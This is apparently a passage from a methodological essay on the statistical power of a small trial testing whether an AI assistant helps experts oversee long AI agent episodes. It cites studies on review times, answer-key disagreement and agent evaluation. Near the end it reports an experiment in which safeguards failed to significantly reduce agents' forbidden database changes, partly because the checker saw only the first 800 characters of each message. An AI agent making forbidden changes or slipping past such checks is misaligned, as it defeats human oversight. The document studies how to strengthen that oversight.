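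Published review times vary widely, mostly because the reviewers had different tasks. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, collected screen recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Reviewers spent 15 minutes per recording, or 212.5 hours in total, confirming that 850 recordings did not satisfy a given instruction. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) took 20 to 30 minutes per agent episode to check errors that an AI judge had already flagged. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and code, taking an average of 68 minutes per case.

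Reviews of substantial professional work take longer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare finished products such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* puts the average at 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the task.

None of these figures covers a full check of an agent's record on a task that takes many hours, so four hours of review per episode is an assumption. If review takes about 27% of the working time, as in the last example, a four-hour review corresponds to a task that would take an expert about 15 hours.

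| What the expert reviews | Time for each | Hours for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A recording that should not satisfy its instruction | 15 minutes | 15 |
| Errors flagged in an agent episode | 20 to 30 minutes | 20 to 30 |
| Two evaluations of an agent | 68 minutes | 68 |
| Finished professional work | 109 minutes | 109 |
| A complete long episode (assumed) | 4 hours | 240 |

The trial would therefore take 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one expert.

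Sixty reviews is a lot compared with some recent work. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks, the hardest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. AI agents made about 2,000 attempts, but experts graded only 12 of them because such grading is "extremely time-consuming". The comparison with an AI judge covered 1,152 verdicts, about 96 per spreadsheet, but those verdicts come from only 12 independent pieces of work.

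Larger studies are possible with enough money or labour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per AI model tested. At over an hour each, the comparisons took at least about 2,000 hours per model. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students reviewed 1,200 long agent records to find the step where each went wrong, using AI summaries to navigate them. Neither study compared two ways of overseeing an agent, but both show that the limit of 30 episodes per condition comes from the budget.

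### Earlier gains in a trial of this size

The table below shows how likely the trial would be to detect each earlier result if that result were the true effect. The last column uses the normal approximation with 30 independent judgements per condition.

| Earlier comparison | Accuracy | Judgements per condition for 80% power | Power with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: debate against no transcript | 60% to 88% | 35 | 74% |
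| Rahman and colleagues: debate against consultancy, mainstream judges | 55.9% to 71.1% | 154 | 24% |
| Khan and colleagues: debate against consultancy | 78% to 88% | 218 | 18% |
| Michael and colleagues: debate against consultancy | 74% to 84% | 257 | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues: highlighted evidence against source links | 75.0% to 82.1% | 514 | 10% |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate against first answers, mainstream judges | 64.2% to 71.1% | 717 | 9% |
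| Jain and colleagues: search evidence, larger estimate | 67.3% to 73.3% | 906 | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: new display of the trace | 72.9% to 77.1% | about 1,700 | 7% |
| Jain and colleagues: search evidence, smaller estimate | 69.3% to 73.3% | about 2,000 | 6% |

In the bottom rows, the power is barely above the 5% false-positive rate, so a significant result would be almost equally likely whether the method worked or not.

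Only the first row is encouraging, but it is the least relevant to this trial. An expert reviewing an agent episode has the whole record, so any new method has to improve on what the expert can already find there. All the comparisons in which people could look things up or read the trace are in the lower half of the table.

These figures are optimistic. Published gains tend to be too large, as earlier calculations showed. If the true gain from human debate is seven points instead of ten, the trial's power falls from 16% to 10%. The normal approximation also overstates power in small samples. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the p-value directly from the possible counts, would detect the rise from 60% to 88% only about 62% of the time.

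### When reviewers are already good

If experts without the assistant are right 75% of the time, the largest possible gain is 25 percentage points, which the trial can barely detect.

If the assistant prevents every mistake, the result of Fisher's exact test depends only on how many mistakes the unassisted experts make in their 30 episodes. Five mistakes give p = .052 and six give p = .024, so they must make at least six for the difference to be significant. With an error rate of 25%, they make six or more in 80% of trials, so at that error rate the trial has 80% power only if the assistant prevents every mistake.

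With 20 episodes per condition, if the assisted group makes no mistakes, the difference is significant only when the unassisted group makes at least five. Five is the expected number, and the unassisted group reaches it 59% of the time, so the trial would fail to detect a perfect assistant about two times in five.

Power falls quickly as baseline accuracy rises. If unassisted experts are right 85% of the time, the 30-episode trial has 29% power to detect an improvement to 100%. If they are right 90% of the time, it has 7% power. A team that expects its experts to do this well has no reason to run the trial as a test of accuracy, although it might still learn whether the assistant saves time.

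### How to read the result

If the assistant raises accuracy from 74% to 84%, the most likely result is about 22 correct judgements out of 30 without it and 25 with it. The observed gain of ten points matches the true gain, but its 95% interval runs from about −11 to +31 points, so the team could not tell whether to adopt the assistant or drop it.

The observed difference has to be about 20 points to reach significance, so a true gain of ten points would be detected only when chance at least doubles it in the sample. Fisher's exact test requires a larger difference. If the unassisted experts get 22 out of 30 right, the assisted experts have to get 29, a difference of 23 points. Under the normal approximation, significant estimates would average about 26 points, or 2.6 times the true gain.

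If the true gain were four points, from 69.3% to 73.3%, a significant result would be almost meaningless. Significant estimates would be about seven times too large on average, and about one in six would have the wrong sign, making a helpful assistant look harmful.

The trial might not reveal even the direction of the effect. With a true ten-point gain, the assisted experts would get more episodes right than the unassisted ones in about four trials out of five. With a four-point gain, they would do so in slightly fewer than three out of five, which is not much better than chance.

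### Fifteen episodes with a defect

The team probably cares most about whether the assistant helps experts catch failures. If half the episodes contain a defect, only 15 per condition can be used to measure this, so the MDE is larger. To reach it, the assistant would have to raise the detection rate from 54%, as in the web-agent experiment, to about 94%. With a baseline of 39%, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed, the rate would have to rise to about 84%.

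Fisher's exact test also limits power. If experts with the assistant catch all 15 defects, those without it must miss at least five for the difference to be significant. If they normally catch 60%, they miss at least five in 78% of trials, so even perfect detection with the assistant gives slightly less than 80% power.

Drawing episodes at random from an agent's ordinary work could make the balance much worse. The best agent Poeltl and colleagues tested passed 16% of its spreadsheet tasks. A random 30 of its attempts would include about five passes, and an expert who rejected everything would be right 84% of the time. With an agent that rarely fails, an expert who approved everything would also usually be right. The team therefore has to choose the mix of passes and failures deliberately.

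Lù and colleagues have a convenient way to create defective cases without editing a record. Their annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair matched each instruction with coherent work that did not follow it. In one example, the instruction was to design a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed a person using a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting the design as requested.

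This method guarantees enough failures, and they are plausible because every later step looks normal. But the mistakes come from a mismatch between two human requests, so they may differ from those agents make on their own. A team that used only such cases could learn whether its assistant finds ignored requirements, but little about whether it finds invented data or hidden side effects.

### The limit set by the number of episodes

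More experts could review each episode, but that would help less than the extra hours suggest. Miller gives a formula for tests with several answers per question that also fits several experts per episode. With K experts on each of n episodes per condition, it becomes

MDE = 2.80 × √{[ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / n}

The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much judgements of the same episode vary within each condition. Adding experts averages out this variation but does not change ω², which comes from differences between episodes. When each condition has its own episodes, ω² is the sum of the two conditions' variances in episode difficulty.

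Suppose that episodes differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 25 points. This is a plausible figure: the six hidden coding defects had a standard deviation of about 19 points, and one of Miller's examples, in which difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, implies 29. Each condition then contributes 0.25², or 0.0625, and ω² is 0.125. With unlimited experts the other terms vanish, which leaves

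2.80 × √(0.125/30) = 0.181

or about 18 points. No number of experts can bring the MDE below this. The baseline in the next table is 60%, and the spread in difficulty is the same in both conditions.

| Experts per episode | MDE | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 240 |
| 3 | 23 points | 720 |
| 10 | 20 points | 2,400 |
| unlimited | 18 points | unlimited |

The 30-point figure for one expert already includes the differences between episodes, because the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgement comes from both the episode and the expert. Only the part due to the expert shrinks as more people review the same episode.

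Adding episodes reduces both parts. The 720 hours needed for three experts per episode could instead cover 90 episodes per condition with one expert each. The MDE would then be 19 points, compared with 23 for 30 episodes with three experts each. Even with unlimited experts per episode, detecting a ten-point gain would take 98 episodes per condition.

If two different experts judged each of the same 30 episodes, one with the assistant and one without, the MDE would fall from 30 to about 25 points for the same 60 reviews, provided the assistant helps about equally on every episode. Planned early stopping could save hours if the gain is very large or clearly absent, but it would not make smaller gains detectable.

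### Mistakes in the answer key

All these calculations assume that the team knows which episodes are correct. That is easy when software can check the outcome, but long tasks often require human judgement, and people disagree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a study in which two people independently labelled 120 customer-service episodes by AI agents. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of episodes, and on whether it had followed company policy in 65%. Agreement on company policy rose to 74% after a meeting to settle the criteria. They had to resolve at least one disagreement in 62 of the 120 episodes, even though these tasks were short compared with a day's work.

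If two labellers make mistakes independently and equally often, 84% agreement means each is wrong about 9% of the time. An answer key with that error rate marks some correct judgements wrong and some incorrect ones right, which pulls measured accuracy in both conditions towards 50%. A true rise from 60% to 90% would look like a rise from 58% to 83%, and the trial's power to detect it would fall from 82% to 59%.

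A second labeller and a careful discussion of disagreements would reduce the error, as in Im's study, but would take much more time. If setting the key also takes four hours per episode, one labeller adds 240 hours and two add 480, which is twice as many hours as the trial itself.

Correct episodes may be harder to certify than defective ones, because a single clear violation proves that an episode failed, while proving success means checking every requirement. Lù and colleagues kept all 850 mismatched pairs of recordings and instructions as failures. But they excluded 327 (38%) of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions because reviewers had concerns that nobody could resolve, even though people had made these recordings specifically to carry out those instructions.

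### How other agent experiments plan their samples

Several power analyses from 2026 show how large a sample experiments on AI agents can need. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a planned experiment, not yet run, that would restart an agent mid-task with an altered record of its earlier actions. The main part would use 288 starting points from 144 tasks, with three repetitions in every condition, and could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points.

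Two smaller parts, with 36 to 48 starting points each, could detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. An earlier draft gave minimum detectable differences of 8 to 12 points for these parts and 4 to 5 for the main part. Pakhomov and Nijkamp corrected both estimates and now use the small samples only to check the direction of an effect. A trial with 30 episodes per condition and one judgement of each is even smaller.

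In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied how many times researchers should repeat a coding test to compare two agents. They ran agents ten times on the same 500 software problems and found that an agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, or 4,500 episodes, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs. Their calculation accounts only for random variation between runs on those 500 problems, so a claim about new problems would need more data.

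Software tests scored all of those episodes. Expert review of 4,500 episodes at four hours each would take 18,000 hours per agent, so findings about sample sizes for automatic benchmarks apply poorly to human oversight.

Experiments in which a language model makes the judgements have the same advantage. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) examines whether emotional narratives change language models' decisions. It reports an MDE of about 44 points with 20 decisions per condition, though its own formula gives 42. Combining 14,618 decisions lowers the MDE to about two points. A human trial can start with the same 44-point MDE but has no comparable way to reduce it.

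Simple formulas can also be too optimistic when the data come from a few groups of related observations. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) analyses data from 12 groups and estimates power by simulating the experiment many times and running the planned test on each simulated data set. According to the paper, ordinary formulas would substantially overstate power because they ignore both the correlation within groups and the small number of groups. For one type of effect, no difference in the simulated range was large enough to detect reliably.

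The planned trial has a similar problem, since few teams could recruit 60 different experts. If 12 experts each review five episodes, and judgements by the same expert have a correlation of 0.08, as in the web-agent experiment, each condition's 30 judgements carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. This loss and the small number of experts together raise the MDE from 30 to about 35 points. A simulation would show this before reviewing begins.

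Jarmak recommends estimating the variation from a pilot and adding a margin. This is sound advice but hard to follow when episodes are long. A pilot of ten reviews takes 40 hours, and if six of the ten judgements are right, the 95% confidence interval for baseline accuracy runs from 31% to 83%. The team would do better to calculate power for several baselines and go ahead only if the trial makes sense for most of them.

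### Reasons to run the trial anyway

Long episodes may leave more room for improvement than the short tasks in earlier experiments. A person looking through hundreds of screenshots can easily miss the one that matters, and an assistant that points to it could replace a long search with a quick check. In the coding experiment, only one programmer in 12 fixed the hardest defect. If unassisted experts miss most problems in long episodes, a gain of 30 points becomes plausible.

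The possible gain depends on whether the assistant finds the right step. On the harder part of the *AgentHorizon* test, the best AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, correctly rejected 90% of failures but accepted only 72% of successes, for an average of 81%. Experts who started at 60% and followed its judgments would gain 21 points on an even mix of successes and failures, and the trial would have about 45% power. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 averaged 93%, and following it would give the trial about 90% power. However, the researchers sorted the cases by how often other AI models judged them correctly, so the easier cases are easier partly by selection, and experts might not need help with them.

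A newer model would probably do better on the harder cases, which could strengthen the argument for expecting large gains. But if experts gain mainly by following an accurate AI, the team could measure the AI's accuracy on far more episodes without expert reviews. The trial is more informative when the experts are expected to contribute something the AI lacks.

Another reason to run the trial is that the team would want to know, before using the assistant, if it made experts much worse. But from a baseline of 75%, accuracy would have to fall to about 41% for the trial to detect the drop reliably. Wrong verdicts from the AI fact-checker caused a serious loss, lowering raters' accuracy from 61.5% to about 45%, and the trial would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

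As in the twelve-person study, individual failures are easier to see than average effects. If the assistant leads experts to approve a dangerous action in one episode out of ten, there is a 96% chance of seeing at least one case in 30 episodes. Seeing no cases is weaker evidence, because a true rate of nearly 10% could still produce none in 30 episodes.

Im's experiment shows how useful it can be to read individual episodes. It tested safeguards that check an AI agent's changes to a database before they take effect. Across 2,160 episodes, no safeguard significantly reduced forbidden changes. The episode records showed a likely reason for some of the trouble, which was that the checking system received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the order status it needed was at character 950, so it kept rejecting a legitimate change. Im did not measure how much of the overall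 result this fault explains, but a developer could fix it without knowing that.

This is a good reason to read 60 episodes carefully, but a weaker reason to divide them into two groups and compare the accuracies, because the fault would have been just as visible without a comparison.

The remaining argument for a small trial is that its results can be combined with those of others. Nine trials of this size would provide enough judgements to detect a rise from 74% to 84%, although detecting the smallest gain in the table would take 67 trials. At 240 hours each, nine trials would take 2,160 hours, roughly the minimum that Patwardhan and colleagues spent on grading a single AI model. That is a lot of time, but it might be feasible if several organisations shared the work.

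Pooling works only if the trials use similar methods and outcome measures and the teams publish every result. If only the significant results appear, their average will overstate the effect, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance. Each trial also needs new episodes, since reusing the same ones would leave the 18-point limit in place.

The strongest reason against the trial is that shorter episodes would yield far more judgements in the same 240 hours. If each episode took 30 minutes to review, there would be 240 judgements per condition instead of 30. The MDE from a 60% baseline would fall to 12 points, and the power to detect a rise from 74% to 84% would increase from 16% to 77%. However, shorter episodes may not reproduce what makes long ones hard, such as losing track of an early mistake, so the result might not apply to long episodes.

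A team could therefore reasonably measure the assistant's effect on shorter episodes and spend a few dozen hours watching experts use it on long ones. The 30-against-30 comparison is worth running mainly when the team has an independent reason to expect a gain of around 30 points, or has partners who will repeat the trial with new episodes. In either case, the team should write down before the first review that a non-significant result will not count as evidence that the assistant doesn't help.
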